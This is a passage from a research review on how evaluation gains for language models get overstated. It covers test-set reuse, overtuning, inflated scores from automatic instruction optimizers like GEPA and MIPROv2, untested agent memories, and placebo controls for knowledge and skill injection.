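Arora and Zhang give a third explanation. They imagine an expert who has been asleep since the test set was created and must now reproduce a new model from instructions. Instructions of *k* bits can describe at most 2^*k* models, which limits how far luck can push the best one's measured error below its true error. They estimate that ResNet-152, an image model with many millions of learned numbers, takes 426 bits to describe to an expert who already knows AlexNet, an earlier network. ResNet-152's measured error on ImageNet was 4.49%, counting an image as correct if the right label was among the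 model's top five guesses. Their bound puts its true error at 7.39% at most, so reuse of the test set can't account for more than about 3 points.

### How often tuning ends badly

The image benchmarks and Kaggle contests show what happens when a whole community reuses a test set. Developers choosing a configuration more often run a single search on a modest number of selection items. Schneider and colleagues studied this second situation by reanalyzing seven public collections of tuning runs for conventional models such as neural networks and boosted decision trees. Every collection included the score that guided the search and the score on a separate test set.

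The earlier figure of 60% of runs without overtuning was calculated after excluding the roughly 38.5% of runs that had almost nothing to gain. Of the remaining runs, about 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement the search had found, while about 10% lost all of it and ended with a configuration worse than the first one tried.

A 10% chance of ending up worse off is fairly high for a procedure meant to improve a system. The risk varied greatly between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of runs and lost the whole improvement in more than 15%.

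To find out why, the researchers fitted a statistical model to one of the bad collections, where each search tried 500 configurations on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 items. Using 5,000 items instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Flexible methods were more prone to it, and the odds for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, were about five times those for a simple linear model. The odds also rose with the number of configurations tried, but leveled off before the search ended.

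In the fitted model, the winning score for CatBoost was about 5 points too high with 500 items, a fifth of which guided the choice, and about 2.5 points too high with 5,000 items. These figures are approximate because the model adds up the effect of each factor and ignores interactions between them.

The same collection includes searches that used earlier scores to pick the next configuration, which makes them adaptive in the sense of the worst-case theory. Overall, they did no worse than random search. The two programs tested had 9% and 21% higher odds of some overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of the two also ended with slightly better true performance. So adaptivity alone needn't do much harm when a search adjusts only a few numerical settings.

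### Tuning 36,000 models on test data

None of this work isolates the effect of openly tuning on the test set, although many researchers do it. The organizers of popular benchmarks often withhold the official test answers, so researchers both tune and report on the validation set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known examples, including the original work on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and reports the first systematic experiment on the consequences.

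They used five benchmarks. MNIST-1D consists of small artificial signals, CIFAR-10 of images, and the other three (RTE, MRPC and CoLA) are short language tasks. On each benchmark, they ran eight types of model 30 times each. In every run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, drew 30 random configurations and trained a model with each. That makes 7,200 models per benchmark, or 36,000 in total.

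Each run has two winners, one with the best validation score and one with the best test score, and the researchers compared them on the test set. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same random split, so neither winner should be truly better on average, and any extra points for the test-tuned winner are inflation. A check on CIFAR-10 supports this. On 2,000 independent images, the validation-tuned winners averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned winners averaged 86.12%.

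The table shows results averaged over the eight model types. The last two columns give the number of types that overtook a rival when only that type was tuned on the test set and when all eight were, respectively.

| Benchmark | Test items per run (approx.) | Inflation (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Overtook a rival, tuned alone | Overtook a rival, all tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
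| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4 | 1 |

Inflation was smallest by far on the benchmark with the most test items. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, it was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, which is how much a model's score typically varied when it was retrained on a new split. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that inflation is real but no larger than the usual noise in results.

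That comparison is fair for a single reported run. But run-to-run noise can raise or lower a score, so averaging reduces it, while inflation always raises the score and remains after averaging. Inflation would therefore be the larger error for a team that averages many runs. Over 30 runs on MNIST-1D, for example, the noise in the average is about 0.4 points (2.18 divided by √30), while the inflation is still 1.13.

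Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the rankings, because all the scores rose by similar amounts. Only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival, from initial gaps of 0.30 and 0.14 points, and the winner on every benchmark stayed the same. When only one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set climbed into the top ranks of a published leaderboard for predicting properties of drugs.

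The figure of 2 in 40 comes from scores averaged over 30 runs. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs, depending on the benchmark. This is less than the 2.5 to 7.2 pairs whose order differed between runs without any test-tuning.

### Near-identical configurations

Each search tried only 30 random configurations and did not use earlier scores to choose later ones. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive methods could produce more inflation. When they reran one model with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, inflation stayed small relative to the noise. But this rerun covered only one model on an artificial benchmark, and the larger test set would itself have reduced the inflation.

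The models' scores were also far apart. The best type was more than 10 points ahead of the worst on MNIST-1D and more than 14 ahead on RTE, so adding a point or two to every score can't change the ranking much. This assumes, as Fregonara and colleagues state explicitly, that true differences are larger than the differences due to the sample of test items.

Configurations of extra knowledge can easily violate it. Suppose two retrieval settings give different outcomes on a share *q* of the questions. The true difference between them can't exceed *q*, while the noise in measuring it on *n* questions is about √(*q*/*n*), as before. If *q* falls from 10% to 1%, the largest possible true difference falls tenfold, but the noise falls only by a factor of about three. So the more alike two configurations are, the harder it is to tell which is better.

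With 400 questions and *q* at 1%, only four questions decide the comparison. If one setting wins three of them and loses one, it leads by half a point. Two equally good settings would split the four at least that unevenly more than 60% of the time. Choosing the wrong setting does little harm, since the two can't truly differ by more than a point. But a paper that reports the half point as evidence for a new retrieval method would have almost no support for its claim.

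The percentages from Schneider and colleagues don't cover this case well either. A sweep over near-identical settings will often have less than 0.1 points of true improvement to find, which would put it among the 38.5% of runs they left out.

Unequal tuning is a bigger concern for reported gains. A benchmark gain is usually the difference between the best of many configurations and an unaided model that had no retrieval settings to tune. This is closer to the unfair comparison, in which 18 of 40 models overtook a rival, than to the one in which everyone tuned on the same data. Comparisons between two sources of knowledge can have the same flaw. For example, Poulenard and colleagues tuned every setting for retrieved passages but only some for G-Retriever, though their gains were large enough that this probably made little difference. For a gain of a point or two, a fair comparison would allow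 the same number of tuning attempts for each source and tune the baseline's instruction too.

Benchmarks for extra knowledge are also small. Inflation averaged 1.8 points on RTE, which had about 509 test items. If inflation is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items, it would be a little over 4 points on SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks. This estimate is rough because the tasks and models are very different, but 4 points is about the size of the smallest average gain from skills there.

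Finally, the worst-case theory assumes that the analyst sees only a score after each attempt. A developer who reads the failed questions before rewriting an instruction learns much more, and can write it into the instruction. Picking one of 16 configurations takes 4 bits to describe, while a 500-character instruction takes about 500 bits, at the rate of one bit per character that Arora and Zhang use for English. For a system with about 50% accuracy on 400 questions, the main term of their bound allows roughly 6 points of inflation from picking the configuration and more than 60 from writing the instruction. Both figures are upper limits rather than predictions, and the second is too high to rule anything out.

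## How far do automatic searches over instructions and memories overstate their gains?

A developer can have a language model, the proposer, do the reading and rewriting. A program then keeps the proposer's best new version if it scores higher than the current one, the incumbent, on a selection set. The cycle repeats, often for dozens of rounds. The same loop can edit an agent's memories, its tools or the code around the model, because it needs only something to change and a score.

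Automatic searches could inflate gains more than ordinary tuning does, because every score requires model calls and the selection set is therefore often tiny. A developer would naturally read the rising score in the program's log as progress.

### How GEPA and MIPROv2 search

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that keeps a pool of candidates, starting with the original system. To choose a parent in each round, GEPA finds the top scorers on each validation item, drops any candidate that another one dominates, and samples from the rest in proportion to how many items they lead on. It runs the parent on a few training items and shows a model the transcripts with feedback such as error messages, and the model writes a revised instruction. If the revision does better than the parent on those same items, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.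 When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The validation items therefore affect both which candidates the search builds on and which one it finally selects. The search can build on a candidate that did well on a single item by luck.

MIPROv2 builds on a method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). A proposer first writes a fixed set of candidate instructions, guided by a summary of the data and the program. The method also collects worked examples by running the original system on training questions and saving the transcripts that ended in good answers. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and the search tries the promising ones on small random batches. It periodically scores the current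 leader on the full set, and it returns the best of the combinations scored this way.

The published gains in both papers come from separate test sets, so luck on the validation items can't inflate them. GEPA's average gain over six benchmarks was 9.6 points with Qwen3 8B and 12.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Test scores can also show that the search chose badly. A variant of GEPA that merges candidates lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 36.9% to 28.2%. The original system was among the candidates, so the program that replaced it must have scored at least as well on validation. Luck may not be the only cause of the drop, because validation and test questions can differ in kind.

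Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also report scores on the training items that guided their search, usually 500, so we can calculate how much those scores overstate the gains. On the four tasks with separate development sets, the gain on training items exceeded the test gain by 7.3, 3.3, 0.8 and −2.7 points, an average of about 2. However, many developers have far fewer than 500 items.

### The preregistered experiment

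Hu and Tang ran the basic loop with two small Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each rewriting its own instruction. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Every run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question.", and went through 20 rounds of four rewrites. They held out 600 items for each task.

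In exploratory runs, they scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including the ones the loop rejected. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. This makes sense if the first rewrite adds what the short instruction obviously lacked, and later changes are more likely to remove something useful than to add it.

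They then committed in writing to five hypotheses and a design before starting 336 new runs. They drew 600 fresh held-out items per task and ran eight seeds (independent repeats with different random draws) in each main condition. They now took the failures shown to the proposer from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. They disclose some deviations, including writing the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs had finished.

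The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, which keeps any rewrite that scores higher than the incumbent. All figures are in points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
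| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, logged accuracy rose by 12.5 points while actual accuracy fell by 0.6.

A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC in 15 of 16 paired runs. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where the gap was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points there, so there may have been little improvement to find, even with a more accurate score.

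The TREC gains are real, but they started from very low accuracy, about 10% for the 1.5B model and about 37% for the 7B model. When Hu and Tang wrote a 141-word instruction defining the 50 labels, the 7B model rose to 54.5%, a gain close to the loop's after 20 rounds. The same definitions barely helped the 1.5B model, which improved much more with the loop.

Hu and Tang also ran the loop on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction, which is closer to what a developer with a working system would do. Over eight seeds with 16 selection items, the measured gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −1.5 and 0.2, an overstatement of more than 11 points on both tasks. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added four of the eight seeds after seeing the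 first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory, but the overstatement with 16 items is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

### The optimizers' validation scores

Hu and Tang gave GEPA and MIPROv2 the same tasks, with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the instructions. GEPA was limited to 1,000 scored answers per run. The next table compares the gain on the validation items with the gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over five seeds.

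| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
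| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA overstated its gain on TREC by 19.6 points because, on the 16 validation items, the winning program scored 14.1 points too high and the starting program happened to score 5.5 points too low. A developer who rechecks only the winning program's score on new items would miss the starting program's 5.5 points.

Longer searches overstated the gains measured on 16 items even more. In new runs with 2,250 scored answers, the measured gain on TREC reached 45.0 points, but the held-out gain was 18.5. When GEPA started from one of its own best programs, the measured gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

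Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA uses most of its budget on validation and suggest trying smaller validation sets. In Hu and Tang's runs, this did no detectable harm to the program GEPA returned. Because the budget was fixed, using 16 items instead of 256 let GEPA search far more. After 2,250 answers, its pool held 91 programs instead of 9. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 ran 24 trials with either set, choosing among nearly identical instructions, and the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC but required 16 times as many answers. So a small validation set can be reasonable for a search on a tight budget, but its score is almost worthless as a measure of progress.

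### Stricter acceptance and lock-in

Demanding stronger evidence could keep a search from accepting bad rewrites by luck. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The program starts with one unit of money and compares the rewrite with the incumbent one question at a time, ignoring questions that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money that the rewrite is the one that is right, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the rewrite if the money ever reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The program can stop at any point without weakening this guarantee.

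Shawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with 40 selection items and 120 separate audit items. In one experiment, Shawn planted a harmful line in the starting instruction, so removing it brought a very large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement on the audit items. PACE made one change, the right one, in each of the five runs. With the 1.5B model, the two rules ended at the same accuracy. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that Shawn doesn't claim the averages differ.

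In a second experiment, there was no large gain to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of them false according to the audit, and the 0.5B model lost 4.9 points. PACE made almost no changes. The labels are noisy, because a 120-item audit will often miss a real gain of a point or two, but that can't explain such a large difference in the number of changes.

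Hu and Tang got less encouraging results when they tested three stricter rules for accepting rewrites over whole runs. The first was a standard significance test for paired outcomes. The second chose a rewrite on half of the selection items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third set its threshold based on how often rewrites truly helped in an earlier pilot. With 16 items, the significance test accepted two changes across eight runs of the 1.5B model on TREC and one across eight runs of the 7B model. It ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance, respectively. The other two rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points behind on average over all settings, with uncertainty ranges that just include zero.

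The results probably disagree mainly because the available gains differed in size. Removing Shawn's planted line improved accuracy by more than 50 points, which a strict test can detect on a handful of questions, and no other change in the run offered a worthwhile gain. On TREC there were several moderate gains, and a strict test on 16 items missed most of them. Shawn also found a hint of this with a milder planted line that lowered accuracy by 18 points, where PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

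The two studies also differ on whether greedy acceptance makes a system worse. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs showed a 5.4-point loss on Banking77, but their preregistered runs did not reproduce it. That loss and Shawn's 4.9 points each came from only three seeds, so neither is strong evidence. Hu and Tang did not test a 0.5B model, which may be more fragile.

Oddly, the stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang looked at one decision at a time, but the advantage disappeared over whole runs on a reused set. On fresh sets of 16 items, the average greedy decision lost 0.47 points and the pilot-based rule gained 0.28. PACE gained 0.02, mostly by accepting almost nothing.

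Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 55% happens to answer 12 of the 16 selection items correctly and becomes the incumbent, with a recorded score of 75%. A new rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% now needs 13 correct answers to replace it. If the two scores are independent, the chance of that is about 13%. Had the incumbent scored 9 out of 16, close to its true accuracy, the chance would have been about 69%. So after a few rounds, greedy acceptance behaves like a strict rule anyway, which protects the system from harmful rewrites but also blocks some good ones.

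Some of the evidence fits this. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. When the incumbent had already won on the same items, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by an average of 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the winner's-curse formula gives for fresh items.

It is still unclear whether lock-in makes the search miss real improvements. A new rewrite often resembles the incumbent and may get the same lucky questions right, which would reduce the incumbent's advantage. Few late rewrites were accepted, but few were clearly better. About 14% seemed to improve accuracy by less than 1.8 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero even with 600 items.

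The most direct test drew new selection items every round, so a lucky score from an earlier round could not carry over. The loop then accepted twice as many changes, but its final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that lock-in may help when most rewrites are harmful. However, the test covered only one setting with three seeds, and the runs with new items also produced fewer valid rewrites per round. No experiment in the study varied only the incumbent's luck.

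Lock-in might also help explain why Shawn's second experiment had so many more changes. Hu and Tang score an instruction on each item once and store the answer, so a lucky score lasts. Shawn's models gave partly random answers, and PACE's published procedure runs the incumbent again for each comparison. If the greedy version did the same, the incumbent would have received a new score each round, and an earlier lucky score would have done much less to block changes.

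### A 64-item audit

A developer can correct the reported gain without changing the search. Hu and Tang took the starting instruction and the one the loop had kept after 19 rounds, and scored both on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses to score rewrites.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points. Shrinking each accepted gain with the winner's-curse formula required no new items and removed nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The formula corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks because it doesn't account for luck that all the candidates share.

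An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average true gain in these runs was 6.2. The audit can show that a claimed gain of 39 points is closer to 19, but it is too small to distinguish a 2-point gain from no gain, which would take several hundred items. It also helps little when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own figure had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit.

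### Memories that nobody tests

Many memory systems have no selection step. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two that write memories after each task and keep them without checking whether they help. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from both successes and failures. The researchers ran both systems with GPT-5-mini on three web-browsing benchmarks and repeated every experiment three times.

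A loop without a selection step avoids the winner's curse, but its reported gain can still mislead. Earlier studies usually reported one run, and results can vary considerably between runs. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison is weak evidence because a standard deviation from three runs is very rough, but it is plausible that memory increases variation, since a chance event early in a run changes what the agent remembers for every later task.

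The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena, the best-known of the three benchmarks, usually starts with easier tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank gained a statistically insignificant 1.5 points over no memory. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, it lost 4.5 points. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so a developer relying on the usual order could adopt a memory system that makes the agent worse. Testing on more tasks in the same helpful order wouldn't reveal the problem.

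Some of the harmful memories were easy to spot. The agent repeatedly saved reminders to use programming interfaces that its browser-only environment didn't have. When a map site loaded slowly, the agent estimated distances with a formula for points on a sphere, sometimes got the right answer, and then saved the method. Giving the memory writer clearer instructions, error messages and grading criteria recovered 31% of the loss, but on shuffled tasks the agent still did worse than it did with no memory.

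Ye and colleagues call for a way to validate memories before keeping them. But the experiments on instructions suggest that testing each memory on a few tasks and keeping the ones that raise the score would bring back the winner's curse.

### Gains from a model that never changed

Self-improvement through further training has a related problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers to math problems and gave an untrained copy the same tests. Any improvement in the copy's scores had to be measurement error.

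One popular measure counts the problems that a model never solved before training and solves at least once afterward. With 128 attempts per problem, this measure counted 7 of 25 competition problems as learned by the untrained copy. The copy had solved each of the seven only once, by luck, so requiring two successes brought the count to zero. But when the researchers compared all 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, the stricter measure still gave an average false rate of 5.8%. The result of a single control run can also be due to chance, and the researchers found that the estimate became stable only with about nine runs.

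They replaced the count with a statistical test for each problem and found no improvement in any of the 11 untrained evaluations. Of the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, three forms of self-training improved at most two per run, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11. These results are consistent with Hu and Tang's real gains on TREC, because instructions that explain a label set can help a model a lot without enabling it to solve harder math problems.

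A model can also lose abilities while its average score rises. Training on answers that matched the known solutions raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but the trained model usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before, compared with about 8 for the untrained copy. The researchers had chosen the problems in this set to be near the edge of the model's ability, so such losses would be rarer on an ordinary mix of problems.

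Another method rewarded answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts, and its internal signal was misleading. Late in one run, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the model was collapsing into endless repetition. The share of test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47% to 96% over the same period.

Results varied between runs even when the training did not collapse. Ordinary training on majority answers changed accuracy by 3.3, −1.5 and 0.7 points across three seeds. A held-out audit of the first run would correctly show that this model had improved, but a developer would need to audit several runs to know whether the method works.

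## Did the knowledge itself cause the gain?

A gain on held-out items doesn't show why the new configuration scores higher. The added knowledge may have contributed nothing, because the new configuration usually also has a longer input, different hints about the answer format, more computation and more tuning. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Comparing scores with and without the knowledge is therefore a weak ablation, but four controls can strengthen it.

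| Control | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo knowledge | Irrelevant content of the same form and length | The effect of the content, apart from length and format |
| Oracle knowledge | Exactly the content the task requires | Whether the model can use the knowledge, and how much imperfect retrieval costs |
| Equal computing budget | No added knowledge, but as many attempts, steps or tokens | Whether the knowledge beats other uses of the same computation |
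| Equal tuning | No added knowledge, but as many tries at finding good settings | Whether the gain comes from the knowledge or from the developer's effort |

The plain comparison, running every task with and without the module, is still the right one for some decisions. As Zhang points out, a developer deciding whether to switch a module on should count its extra computation as part of the module. The comparison measures the module's total effect, but it can't show which part of the module caused the gain.

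The 16.6-point average gain on SkillsBench is a total effect of this kind. It was measured with skills that people wrote for the benchmark's tasks and gave to the agent, so it doesn't show how an agent would do if it had to find the right skill in a shared library. Length and format alone probably don't explain the gain, since the skills that agents wrote for themselves had the same format but lowered scores.

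### Random facts that worked as well as real ones

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a placebo test on five methods for adding facts to BERT-style language models, which are much smaller than today's. These methods find the people, places and things mentioned in a sentence, look them up in a knowledge graph, and give the model the matching facts as text or as vectors (lists of numbers). The researchers replaced those facts with random ones, both when training the model for a task and when testing it. For three of the methods, they also tried random noise. They used 12 datasets, with five random seeds each.

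The table shows F1 scores for two of the methods. ERNIE was tested on labeling what kind of thing a phrase refers to, and K-BERT on finding medical terms in text. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds.

| What the model received | ERNIE, Open Entity | K-BERT, medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 73.6 | 92.5 |
| Matched facts | 75.3 | 94.0 |
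| Random facts | 75.4 | 93.9 |
| Noise | 75.1 | 93.8 |

Adding matched facts raised the score by more than a point in each case, but random facts and noise did just as well. The first two rows alone therefore don't show that the facts caused the gain. Across the five methods, matched and random facts mostly scored within a point of each other, and random facts sometimes scored higher.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the facts as noise, and that a little noise during training helps, as slightly altered training examples do. But the no-knowledge scores come from earlier papers, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how each team trained its models. ERNIE had also learned from matched facts in its original training and may still have benefited from them, since the random facts did not undo that training. The experiment shows only that matching the facts made no difference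 at the final training stage.

The content of the knowledge did matter in a later experiment with a smaller, cleaner source. The model received only the type and general concept of each thing mentioned, for example that Grumpy Cat is a cat and that a cat is an animal. On FewRel, a test of recognizing how two things in a sentence are related, it scored 87.34 with matching concepts and 83.43 with random ones. The published score without added knowledge was 84.89.

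Here the matched concepts scored 3.91 points higher than the random ones but only 2.45 points higher than no added knowledge. The random concepts seem to have done some harm, so a placebo isn't always neutral. All three scores are needed, because the gap to the placebo alone would overstate the benefit of adding the concepts, and the gap to no knowledge alone would understate how much their content mattered.

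### Irrelevant skills and exactly the right skill

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recent models. They built a library of 216,938 skills and gave four models programming and data-processing tasks with automatically checked answers. Each model tried each task with no skills, with the three skills whose titles best matched the task's keywords, and with three irrelevant skills matched to those in length. The net change in the table is the number of tasks solved only with skills minus the number solved only without them.

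| Model | Tasks | Solved with no skills | Net change, retrieved skills | Net change, irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | +1 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | −77 | −57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | −9 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | −4 | 0 |

Retrieved skills did no better than irrelevant ones for any model. Most of Claude Haiku's loss with retrieved skills also occurred with irrelevant ones (last column), so it probably came from the extra text distracting the model rather than from bad advice in the skills.

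The remaining gap of 20 tasks is 1% of the total. Sha and colleagues call the two conditions statistically indistinguishable, but they report p-values only for each model's retrieved skills against no skills, so the retrieved content may do a small amount of real harm. If two conditions give different outcomes on 10% of tasks, it takes about 4,000 tasks for a 1-point difference to be two standard deviations from zero.

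Three of the models solved at least 93% of their tasks unaided, so they had little room to improve. Haiku had more room because it failed about 260 tasks. The researchers also excluded domains in which a model solved nothing without skills, where a skill could have raised the score but not lowered it. This removed 49 tasks for Haiku, too few to reverse its loss. It also removed 49 of Gemini's 503 tasks, almost a tenth, so Gemini's flat result is less certain.

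The next tests used tasks that required knowledge the models lacked. One set relied on invented rules, such as made-up checksums, that only an accompanying skill explained. All four models scored 0% with no skills, irrelevant skills or retrieved skills, and 72% to 100% with the right skill. Retrieval could not help here because the library didn't contain the invented rules.

Another set of 18 tasks used real skills from the library. Each task required details from a specific scientific study, such as the exact dose of a reagent. The models again scored 0% in the first three conditions, and 61% to 78% with the right skill. This time the library did contain the answers, but the search covered only titles and returned unrelated skills, including a guide to monitoring software. Testing only retrieved skills would have made the library look useless, even though the search caused the failure.

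Sha and colleagues chose these tasks because the answers were in the skills, so the 61% to 78% result mainly shows that the models can find a value in a text and report it. It doesn't measure how much skills add to ordinary work. We also learn little from the placebo, because irrelevant text couldn't reveal a reagent dose. The researchers pool the four models' results into 72 trials, although these are the same 18 tasks attempted four times. But a rise from zero to more than 60% in every model is far too large to be luck.

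### Real skills for the wrong document

Irrelevant text of the same length is a crude placebo for a skill, because a good skill often includes general advice that the irrelevant text may lack, such as checking the required format before answering. If so, any gain from that advice will look like an effect of the skill's specific knowledge.

*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a more closely matched control. In its method, Ctx2Skill, a model writes skills about a long document by generating questions about the document and analyzing its failed answers. The paper tested the method on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks about 500 documents and counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of tasks without skills and 16.5% with the skills written for the document at hand. With skills written for a randomly chosen document of a different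 type, it solved 12.5%.

So about 1.4 of the 5.4 points came from general advice or the extra text, while the other 4.0 depended on having the right skills. Each figure comes from a single run. If two conditions give different results on 10% of tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the 1.4 points could be mostly chance, but the 4.0 points are unlikely to be.

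The swap also casts doubt on a simpler method, in which the model writes its skills in a single pass. GPT-4.1 solved 12.3% of tasks with skills it had written this way for the right document, slightly less than with Ctx2Skill's skills for the wrong document. The single-pass skills may have contributed little beyond general advice, though only a swap test on those skills could confirm this.

On tasks that involve applying a set of rules, accuracy fell from 14.8% to 13.5% with the wrong skills and rose to 17.6% with the right ones. The 2.8-point gain over the baseline was therefore smaller than the 4.1-point difference between the right and wrong skills.

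Si and colleagues also checked whether the skills were exploiting the judge's preferences, since GPT-5.1 had judged answers both while the model was writing its skills and in the final evaluation. For skills written and used by GPT-5.2, replacing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 as the judge during skill writing only lowered the final score from 21.4% to 21.2%, compared with 18.2% without skills. The skills are therefore unlikely to be exploiting one particular judge, but the two judges come from the same developer and may share some preferences.

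The model could read the full document in every condition, so the right skills gave it no new facts. They put facts it already had into a more usable form. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested the effect of form more directly. They turned records of an agent's past runs into either a workflow memory, which keeps much of the detail of each run, or a skill, which condenses the same runs into a procedure. Skills scored 6.06 points higher than workflow memories on average.

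In one case, past experience helped or hurt depending on its form. Without any, OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59% of its tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark. Given five successful runs, it solved 45% when they were condensed into a workflow memory and 75% when they were condensed into a skill. But with Google's Gemini agent on the related Terminal-Bench-Pro, the workflow memory beat the skill in five of six mixtures of successful and failed runs. Condensing also leaves out information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

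Jiang and colleagues then labeled a sample of runs by how the skill had affected the agent. The skill had mainly kept the agent to a reliable procedure in 65.7% of the skill cases, and had supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. These labels are judgments, but they are consistent with the kind of tasks involved. Command-line tasks often fail because of a bad setup step, while Sha and colleagues' reagent tasks were impossible without the missing fact. A test of whether knowledge helps can therefore give very different results depending on whether its tasks require facts or procedures.

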